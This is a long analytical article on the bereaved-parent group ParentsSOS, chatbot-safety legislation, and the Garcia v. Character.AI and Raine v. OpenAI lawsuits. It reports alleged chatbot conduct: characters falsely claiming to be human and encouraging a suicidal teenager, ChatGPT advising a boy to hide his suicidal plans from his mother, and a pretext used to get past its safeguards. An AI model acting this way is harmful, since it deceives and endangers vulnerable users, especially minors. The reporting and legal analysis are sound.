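# ParentsSOS and the campaign over AI chatbot harms to children

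## ParentsSOS and how it took up AI chatbots

ParentsSOS, short for Parents for Safe Online Spaces, is a coalition of American parents whose children died after harm that the parents trace to online services. Members call themselves survivor parents. The group began in January 2024 as a campaign for one bill about social media, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). In 2025 it also began campaigning over AI chatbots, alongside a newer group of parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death. Some of those parents have sued the chatbot makers Character.AI and OpenAI.

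### A campaign for one bill

Fairplay, a nonprofit that opposes marketing to children, and The David's Legacy Foundation, an anti-bullying charity, announced the group on January 29, 2024. Fairplay's *Parents who have lost children due to online harms* (2024) called it an "educational initiative" created by the families, with a website that served as a memorial to 19 young people aged 12 to 19. The educational work was always meant to support legislation. Two days after the launch, member families were due at a Senate hearing with the heads of Meta, TikTok, Snap, Discord and X. By February 8 the group had sent the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, a letter from more than 250 families asking for a vote on KOSA, which also ran as a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal, according to Fairplay's *After Landmark Hearing, Parents Look to Schumer* (2024). ParentsSOS itself counted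 20 families at the time, and Fairplay's *Survivor Parents Express Disappointment in Hearing* (2025) gave the same number in December 2025.

The founding families lost children in different ways. Co-founder Maurine Molak's son David died by suicide at 16 after being bullied on Instagram and the messaging app GroupMe. Joann Bogard's son Mason died at 15 after attempting a viral challenge. An algorithm showed him the challenge without his looking for it, according to Bogard (2026) in *Testimony for Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law Hearing*. Two other founding families lost sons on the same day in June 2020, according to Sentinel Colorado (2026): Kristin Bride's son Carson, 16, died by suicide after cyberbullying, and Amy Neville's son Alexander, 14, died from a pill that a dealer had sold him through Snapchat.

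The duty of care in KOSA, the bill that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had introduced in February 2022, linked these cases. It was the part of the bill the parents cared about most, and it would legally require services to take reasonable steps in their design to prevent specified harms to minors. A takedown rule applies once a harmful video exists and someone reports it, whereas a duty of care covers the design features that bring the video, or a stranger's message, to a child. Bogard prefers a duty of care because, she told senators, platforms rarely take down the videos she reports. Every week she searches social media for videos of the kind of challenge that killed her son and finds dozens within minutes.

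The Senate passed KOSA in 2024 by 91 votes to 3. A House subcommittee approved the bill, but the full committee cancelled its session at the last minute, which ParentsSOS attributed to trouble over a separate privacy bill. House leaders left KOSA out of the package of laws they passed at the end of the year, and it lapsed with that Congress. Opponents of such bills worry about free speech, among other things. In April 2026 a spokesperson for House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN's Duffy, in *'Big Tech or families?'*, that the House wanted to protect children while defending the free speech rights of all Americans.

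After that defeat, many of the parents turned to state legislatures. Todd Minor, a ParentsSOS father whose son Matthew died at 12, wrote about the change as it was happening. His *Turning Grief into Action* (Minor, 2025) listed state design codes, warning labels for social media and bills on deepfakes and AI as the year's new hopes. Relying on state laws carried a risk, because under the doctrine of preemption a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject. A weak law from Congress may therefore leave children in some states with less protection than no federal law at all. ParentsSOS faced this problem with KOSA when a later House version dropped the duty of care and barred states from enforcing their own rules. Molak objected to both changes in a statement that Fairplay published.

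### Two kinds of chatbot

A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Character.AI's service consists largely of these. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is sold as an assistant for any task. The categories overlap, because some people confide in general-purpose chatbots much as others confide in companions. Both kinds figure in the deaths behind this campaign. Megan Garcia's suit concerns a Character.AI companion, and the suit by Matthew and Maria Raine concerns ChatGPT.

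The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, distinguishes AI companions from chatbots in general. It would ban companions for minors and require chatbots in general to disclose that they are not human, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Figures on use tend not to separate the two. In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but that figure covers all uses, including homework help.

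### From a video call to a Senate vote

A video call with Garcia, a Florida mother, brought AI to the attention of the older group of parents. She told a number of bereaved parents about her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide after months of talking to a Character.AI character. Most of her listeners blamed social media for their own losses. One of them, Julianna Arnold, whose daughter Coco was among the 19 on the ParentsSOS memorial, remembered hearing "so many echoes" of her own experience and concluding that AI was now the group's issue too. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, a reprinted New York Times report from March 2026, includes her account and dates the call to "two years ago", which is probably a little early. Minor wrote in January 2025 that the parents had "recently connected" with Garcia, and if he meant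 the same call, it took place nearer the end of 2024, around the time she sued.

ParentsSOS took its first clear position on chatbots some months later, after Google announced that it would open Gemini to children under 13. On May 5, 2025, in *Google's Rollout of Gemini AI to Minors* (2025), the group asked lawmakers to prohibit companies from offering AI companions and chatbots to children, with no exception for general-purpose assistants. That goes further than the GUARD Act's ban. The group based its case partly on Google's own advice to families, which warned that children might come across unwanted content and urged parents to remind them that Gemini "isn't human". ParentsSOS thought it irresponsible to leave that judgment to children of eight, nine and ten. Later in May it signed a letter to Google from a coalition led by Fairplay and the privacy group EPIC (2025). The coalition wanted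 Google to stop the rollout and called Gemini an "AI companion".

The fight over state laws came next. The budget bill that the House sent to the Senate in 2025 contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in an open letter from 260 state legislators, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The last phrase mattered to ParentsSOS because a social media feed is arguably an automated decision system, since software decides which post each user sees next. A ban aimed at AI laws could well have reached the state laws on feeds that these parents had helped to pass. Just before the Senate vote, a coalition of more than 130 groups similarly warned that the latest text would freeze a range of state child-safety laws, as MacKenzie reported in *Coalition of Kids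 Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*. Senators Ted Cruz and Blackburn had written that text, but Blackburn then turned against it and helped sponsor the amendment to remove it, which the Senate adopted on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

ParentsSOS's response, *Last week, the Senate helped American families protect their kids online*, listed companion chatbots alongside algorithmic feeds and the deepfakes that criminals use to extort teenagers. The group argued that until Congress passed KOSA, "state laws are all we have". Chatbots were thus one item in an argument about who may regulate technology at all, and the group mentioned Garcia only as "one Florida parent". Garcia had made her own case against the moratorium in a letter to Senator Ashley Moody of Florida, which Dupré covered in *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*.

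### The letter to OpenAI and the December protest

In October 2025 ParentsSOS took up the cause of the Raine family, who had sued OpenAI in August over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the family for all documents about memorial services for Adam, including photographs, videos, eulogies, guestbooks and attendance lists. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". Dupré, who relayed the story for Futurism in *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed*, could not establish why the company wanted the material. One possible reason is that an attendance list identifies people who knew Adam and might testify about his life.

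On October 27 ParentsSOS members wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the request "heartless" and asking him to work with survivor parents on "safety-by-design legislation" instead, according to Fairplay's *Survivor Parents Skewer OpenAI CEO for Harassing Family of Dead Teen* (2025). They also cited what they called "new revelations" that OpenAI had relaxed ChatGPT's limits on talk of self-harm before Adam died. These were allegations in the Raines' amended complaint, which no court had yet tested.

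OpenAI does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. It gave Dupré a statement that expressed sympathy and addressed the amended complaint and OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers, but it did not immediately comment on the memorial records. A month later, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect", and in December it added that it would seek only information relevant to the case. It mentioned neither ParentsSOS nor the memorial records.

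By then some members of Congress again hoped to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. On the evening of December 1, 2025, bereaved parents gathered outside the National Gallery of Art in Washington and projected the words "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto the building. A photograph caption from Heat Initiative (2025), a child-safety group, credits the protest to Heat Initiative, ParentsTogether Action, Young People's Alliance and bereaved families. ParentsSOS was not an organizer, but the caption names four of its mothers among the protesters: Molak, Bogard, Deb Schmill and Christine McComas. ParentsSOS members attended a House hearing on online safety bills the next day. On December 5, ParentsSOS, Fairplay and David's Legacy Foundation signed a letter asking President Trump not to penalize states by executive order for regulating AI. According to the letter,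 which appears in Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), Republican leaders had just agreed to leave preemption out of the defense bill. Trump signed an order against state AI regulation before the end of the year.

### Who belongs to which group

These parents have separate organizations and partly different aims, but they appear at the same events, and news reports tend to treat them as one group.

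Fairplay helped found ParentsSOS and publishes many of its press releases, but it also issues statements under its own name. In October 2025, it welcomed the GUARD Act in its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025).

In early 2025 Arnold and nine other families founded a separate group, Parents RISE, partly to lobby state governments. It took on AI directly, leading 153 parents in October 2025 in urging California's governor to sign a bill restricting companion chatbots for minors, while the Raines wrote to him separately, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety* (2025). The two groups share some history. Jennie DeSerio, a co-founder of Parents RISE (Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Jennie DeSerio*), is the mother of Mason Edens, another of the 19 young people on the first ParentsSOS list. The ParentsSOS website still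 carried a post by Coco's mother in May 2025, some months after Parents RISE began.

The families who sued AI companies or testified to the Senate about chatbots have mostly lobbied under their own names. These families wrote to defend the GUARD Act when it faced a milder rival in April 2026, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

Nothing in ParentsSOS's membership lists suggests that Garcia or the Raines ever joined. Neither family is on the founding list of January 2024 or among the seven parents whom the group welcomed in mid-2025 in *Survivor Parents Join the Fight to Protect Kids Online*. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are also missing from a newer list of 20 young people from 19 families, which Bogard attached to her testimony of May 2026. Either family could have belonged briefly between lists, but nothing points to it. The coalition's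 size had stayed the same, but eight of the original 19 names were gone from the newer list, including Coco, Mason Edens, Carson Bride and Alexander Neville, for reasons that are unclear.

No entry on the 2026 list attributes a death to a chatbot. Bogard did not mention chatbots in her testimony, which was entirely a plea for KOSA. AI has therefore been an addition to ParentsSOS's original campaign, and a fairly small one compared with the work of Parents RISE or Garcia.

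### "Same problems"

Arnold summed up the parents' reasoning as "Same problems, just called a different technology," and added that with AI it was all happening much faster. Their underlying argument is roughly that a company earns more the longer a child stays, so it designs its product to keep children there. In their account, the company releases the product before anyone knows what it does to children and leaves parents to supervise something they cannot see into. When a child dies, the company announces new safety settings and lobbies against a law. Bogard describes most of this sequence for social media, and ParentsSOS said nearly the same about Gemini.

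This account of incentives is plausible for both technologies, but the evidence is much stronger for social media. Two juries found against social media companies in March 2026, after trials that made internal documents public. Meta and Google have said they will appeal. Garcia and several other families settled with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms, so no jury weighed the same claims about a companion chatbot in their cases.

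The likeness is weaker in how the harm happens. A feed ranks other people's posts, and the platform also lets those people contact the child. By the families' own descriptions, 13 of the 20 young people on the 2026 ParentsSOS list died after harm that involved another person online. Five died from drugs, mostly bought from dealers they had met online, three died after sextortion, three after cyberbullying, and two under the influence of other users. Six of the other seven deaths followed viral challenges, which spread through other people's videos.

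A chatbot's software composes a new reply for each user from what that user has just typed and what came before, so nobody has to post the words for an algorithm to find. In a March 2025 exchange, parts of which his family gave to PolitiFact, Adam Raine told ChatGPT that it was his only friend. Its 384-word reply about Raine and his brother ended "Still listening. Still your friend."

This difference helps the parents in one respect, because a company has a harder time claiming that someone else wrote the words when its own software produced them. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online companies from responsibility for what their users post. Bogard's own case against TikTok and Google faced dismissal on that ground and is now on appeal.

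In another respect it makes their case more awkward. Bogard objects that feeds push harmful material at children who never asked for it, and she defends KOSA by saying that it leaves everyone free to search. A chatbot mostly answers what a user types, so a company can say that the user led the conversation. Remedies such as switching off recommendations or blocking messages from strangers would also have no effect on a private conversation between a teenager and a chatbot. The design choices that matter there are whether the chatbot claims to be a friend, how long it will go on talking, and what it does when the user mentions suicide.

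## The Character.AI suits and whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told senators that hers was the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. The suit relied heavily on product liability, the law that holds makers responsible for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning. Judges developed that law for things like cars and water heaters, and Garcia needed the court to apply it to a chatbot.

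### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was a quiet boy, six foot three at 14, who loved music and as a child had wanted to build rockets. The account below of his last year comes from his mother's complaint, as summarized in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so nobody had yet tested them.

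Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked to characters presented as a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters based on Game of Thrones, and some of those conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and had left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media for his troubles. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character about coming home to her, and the chatbot encouraged him to. He died soon afterwards.

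Much of the complaint concerns how the app imitated a person. Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", dots appeared as if someone were typing, and many characters insisted, when asked, that they were real people. The company did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent material, although the app was rated for children 12 and over until August 2024. Garcia also told senators that the app had no way to alert an adult when Sewell mentioned suicide, and that the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help. Character.AI said in May 2025 that it had measures to prevent "conversations about self-harm", according to Claims Journal (2025), but this statement describes the app more than a year after Sewell's death.

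Google was a defendant because Character.AI's technology originated there. The startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA as Google engineers. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees had warned that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google supplied the startup with computing power from 2023, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired both men. Garcia therefore accused Google of making a component of a defective product and knowingly helping to distribute it. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app.

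### Product, design and speech

Garcia's product claims could succeed only if the app was a product. Character.AI answered that it provides a service. It also argued that the First Amendment bars her suit, as it has barred similar claims against other media for decades, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. On this view, a chatbot's conversation is not a product, just as the story in a film is not.

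Judge Anne Conway ruled on the motion to dismiss on May 21, 2025. Florida's courts had never defined "product" for product liability claims, and the legal reference work they follow gives only tangible examples, such as a chair. She drew on a Florida case in which someone hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft sued over the company's app, claiming that it distracted the driver. The trial judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any ideas in it. Conway likewise ruled that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

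Garcia therefore had to show that the design was at fault. She objected in her complaint to a lot of content, including the sexual conversations and what characters said about suicide. She also objected to the design, citing the missing age checks, the lack of any way to report a problem, and the characters' human mannerisms. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims, including those about design, because each would restrict speech that users had a right to receive. Conway let the design claims proceed, reasoning that although conversations may have harmed Sewell, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

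That left the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, and its lawyers warned that a ruling against it could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report published by Middle Tennessee State University. Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights and that the output was not speech anyway. Conway agreed with the company that it could assert those rights, noting that a beer vendor had once been allowed to defend the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she thought the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of software behind these chatbots. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered in a 2024 case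 whether a person who lets an AI decide which posts to remove is still making an expressive choice. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

This ruling left the question undecided, so the company could raise it again. Critics still thought it was badly wrong. FIRE (2025) asked the judge to allow an immediate appeal, arguing that putting words together to convey an intelligible message is "the essence of speech" whatever technology does it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a conservative think tank, also argued that the ruling was mistaken. The critics have a fair point. Barrett was asking about software that removes other people's posts, which is quite different from software that writes sentences for a person to read. And if users have a right to receive what the characters write, as Conway accepted they might, it is not obvious why each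 sentence needs a human author.

### What the ruling left standing

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because in Florida it usually requires offensive physical contact and because the conduct was directed at Sewell when his mother was not present. Garcia had voluntarily dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment went ahead, as did both theories against Google. The founders could argue again after 90 days that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Shazeer did.

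The part of the ruling on negligence may matter most to the parents' wider campaign. Character.AI said it had owed Sewell no duty. Conway agreed that Garcia had no legal authority for claiming a special relationship between the company and Sewell, like the one a hospital has with a patient in its custody. But she found a duty on the more ordinary ground that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. State law already imposes this kind of duty without any act of Congress, but a family can enforce it only after the harm has happened, whereas KOSA's duty of care would apply beforehand.

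Surviving a motion to dismiss is a low bar. Garcia would still have had to prove that the design was defective and that it caused Sewell's death, and disputes over what caused a death are hard to win. In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early wins like this one might give such plaintiffs "false hope".

### The same words in a novel

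If a novelist had written the Daenerys character's lines and a lonely 14-year-old had read them over and over, his parents would almost certainly lose a product liability suit. Conway cited cases in which judges had rejected such claims over Dungeons & Dragons books, a video game that a mother said had inspired a player to stab her son, and games and films that other families blamed for a shooting. A scripted game character is more like a chatbot because it responds to the player, but the Supreme Court has counted "the player's interaction with the virtual world" among the reasons for protecting games. So neither the chatbot's words nor the fact that they come in reply to the user can make Character.AI liable.

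Conway's reason for calling these claims design claims does not really solve the problem, because almost any complaint about content can be turned into a complaint about design. The conversations could not have happened without the app's design, just as the boy could not have read the novel if the bookshop had checked his age.

A more useful test is whether the company could fix the fault without changing what its characters may say. It could check users' ages or alert a parent without altering any story. Crisis response is a harder case, because interrupting a conversation does change what the user reads. But the comparison with a novel is also weakest here, because a book cannot detect that its reader has mentioned suicide, while Character.AI's software has to reply to the message. Garcia's complaint would also apply to a game studio whose scripted character answered every typed confession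 with the same romantic line, even though a human had written the line.

The human mannerisms are harder for her. Novelists also make characters stutter, so a court that called a chatbot's stutter a design defect would be judging a style of writing. A chatbot character's claim to be a real person is different. Readers know that a person in a novel is invented, whatever that person says, but a child who asks an app whether anyone is really there is asking about the app itself, and a false answer looks a lot like false advertising. Conway allowed the deceptive practices claim partly because Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real.

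On this reading, Garcia's case is strongest on the age checks, the missing crisis response and the false claims to be human. The sexual conversations, which she regards as abuse, fit product liability least well. A separate claim relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online in front of a child under 16. Conway let that claim continue, but mainly because neither side had properly argued whether text in a role-play counts as simulating sexual activity.

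### The other families and the settlement

Other families made similar claims. In December 2024 two minors and their parents sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Texas. The legal news service Law360 reported in its headline that the chatbot had encouraged a child to kill his parents. Three more suits followed in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, over a suicide, a suicide attempt and sexual content, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

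In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the cases, including Garcia's. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm representing families, then issued a joint statement praising the company's steps on teen safety. AEI quoted the statement in an article predicting that suits against other chatbot makers would continue.

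A settlement is a contract that binds only the parties. Because no court rules on the facts or the law, it sets no precedent. Garcia's settlement also meant that no appeals court considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Other families can still cite Conway's order, and a judge may find it persuasive, but one trial court's ruling does not bind another. The secrecy also prevents other parents from learning what the companies paid or seeing the evidence that a trial might have made public.

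### Limits on minors

Character.AI changed its product before settling. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the core of its service, by November 25. Until then they could chat for two hours a day, a limit that would shrink as the date approached. The company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators, according to Fortune (2025). The Federal Trade Commission was then studying Character.AI and six other companies. In a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called the changes "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than those of its peers.

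Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that the families' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, hoped other companies would follow but said that developers "still need to take responsibility for what they've done". Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, and the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged in the complaint that the limit applied only to users who reported being under 18, despite the company's claims about age assurance. The policy was also voluntary, so the company or a future owner could reverse it.

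### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

That possibility became a practical concern on October 12, 2026, when Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In a sworn declaration, Adams cited high legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' worries about litigation, and said that 46 states and territories were investigating, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the debts at more than $50 million and emphasized development costs. The lawsuits hurt the company, but on this evidence they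 may not have caused the bankruptcy.

Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using its characters, offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology. The license did not include users' chats, which were for sale with the rest of the business. According to the states, the chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

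Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and for chat records in any sale. They worried that a buyer could undo the limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's draft sale contract then left out all nine of their conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). By November 18, the states had obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of the data, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

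The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million, under terms that would not have required it to keep existing privacy protections. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information, and argued that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made the company name the bidder's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors.

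Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that the company valued at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

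This gives the states much of what they wanted, but probably not all of it. They had objected to selling any chats that users wrote as minors. Someone who confided in a character at 15 and has since turned 18 now has an adult's account, as does a child who gave a false age. The buyer will also receive the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wanted the court to pause the sale until the court knew whether the company had built the models from data it had no right to collect.

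As of December 5, 2026, the court had not approved either sale. It was due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to complete both deals by the end of the month.

The families' position is less clear. Garcia's settlement was still pending in February 2026, when a law firm was claiming a share of it in fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that the parties in Colorado had signed agreements by July 31 but were waiting for judges to approve them, as the law requires when a child settles a claim. If Character.AI had not paid its share by October, the families would generally have to seek it in the bankruptcy along with the other creditors. Google is not bankrupt and would still owe whatever it had agreed to pay.

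## Raine v. OpenAI and the question of causation

The Raines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco state court in August 2025, four months after Adam's death. Like Garcia, they argue that a chatbot is a defective product. OpenAI mainly disputes that the chatbot caused the death, a question Garcia's case had not reached when it settled.

### From schoolwork to confiding

The parents' account below comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues filed in October 2025. Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024. He asked about geometry, the Hundred Years' War, Spanish verbs, medical school and California's rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he began to describe loneliness and boredom. He told ChatGPT that his dog and his grandmother had died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT explained that numbness can follow a loss and offered to talk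 more. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, he found it calming to know that suicide was possible.

His use grew from under an hour a day that month to nearly four hours by March. In March and April he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. It often suggested he seek help but continued the conversations, and his parents allege that it also gave him practical information about methods. On March 27, after Adam described a hard conversation with his mother, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." He died on April 11.

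### What OpenAI's software flagged

OpenAI's software estimates the probability that a message concerns self-harm. By the lawyers' count, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored his age. OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. The software gave a score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which the parents regard as plain evidence of danger.

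Some of these counts are stronger evidence than others. The lawyers also found that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, but long replies repeat words, and a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also adds to the total. A more important question is when the software produced the scores. The lawyers describe real-time monitoring, but OpenAI also lets outside developers run text through its scoring tool, so somebody could have generated the same scores after Adam's death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could detect, but not what it knew in March.

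### Loosened rules and a hurried launch

In July 2022 OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, the company replaced them with a rulebook called the Model Spec, which required ChatGPT to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the parents allege, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed ChatGPT only to take extra care with it. According to Ostrovsky (2025), the family's lawyers say these allegations change the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

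OpenAI's rules support the parents' case less than the parents claim. The 2022 rule covered requests for harmful content, and a teenager describing his feelings is not obviously making one. The later rules still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so some of the replies Adam received seem to have broken them. His use rose after February 2025, but his condition was getting worse at the same time. The 2022 rule also never applied to his conversations, because OpenAI had replaced it four months before he started using ChatGPT.

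The parents also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, to beat a Google event by a day, and that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that the family's lawyers expected to prove that the company had rushed for money.

The test results are firmer evidence than the motive. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. Adam's conversations were very long, so this weakness fits his case well.

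### General and specific causation

The original *Complaint* and the amended one both rely on negligence and on strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Under both, the parents claim a defective design and a failure to warn. They also bring a wrongful death claim for their own loss, a "survival" claim for what Adam suffered before he died, and a claim under California's unfair competition law. The unfair competition claim is based partly on the fact that deliberately helping someone die by suicide is a crime in California. The parents also want the court to order age verification, parental consent and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

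To win damages for the death, the Raines must prove that ChatGPT caused it. Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused the harm in this case. For example, a patient who blames a drug for a heart attack must show, usually from studies of many patients, that the drug can cause heart attacks, and then that it caused this one. In California, a defect must be a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it generally does not count if the same harm would have happened without it.

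Unlike a drug case, a chatbot case can draw on a transcript, so the Raines may have better evidence about what happened to Adam than anyone has about chatbots and suicide in general. Figures on the scale of the problem do not show whether chatbots cause suicides. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to the television station WKBW. Altman has estimated that about 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die by suicide. With so many users, numbers like these could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, or if it saved some lives.

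### The parents' argument and OpenAI's answer

The parents argue first that OpenAI could foresee the harm. The company had written rules for conversations about suicide, so it must have expected them, and Altman had said that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". In its answer of November 25, 2025, OpenAI attributed any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Futurism quoted it. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures, according to Gizmodo.

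The breach of terms is a weak answer on foreseeability, because product makers have to allow for misuse they can reasonably expect, and teenagers often ignore terms of use. It could matter more as a claim of comparative fault, under which a jury reduces damages by the injured person's share of the blame. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists comparative fault and Section 230 among the defenses. The parents allege that ChatGPT suggested the pretext Adam used to get past its safeguards.

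The parents also argue that OpenAI could detect the danger, citing the flags. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post analyzed his account data and counted 74 warnings against suicide. The totals may differ because a referral to a trusted person is not always a warning. Either number shows that ChatGPT tried to direct him to help. But each referral is also evidence that the software had detected the risk, which the parents need to prove for this argument.

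The parents then say that a different design would have interrupted the conversations. They argue that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, so OpenAI knows how to build a hard stop. The comparison is not very good, because cutting off a suicidal person might endanger them, while refusing to reproduce a book endangers nobody. Clinicians recommended a milder response in a letter that the parents' own complaint cites. They wanted ChatGPT to say immediately that it is not human and cannot give the support the user needs, and to direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. But the parents' case does not depend on a flat refusal, since a chatbot that kept talking but never advised a 16-year-old to hide his plans would also have been a different design.

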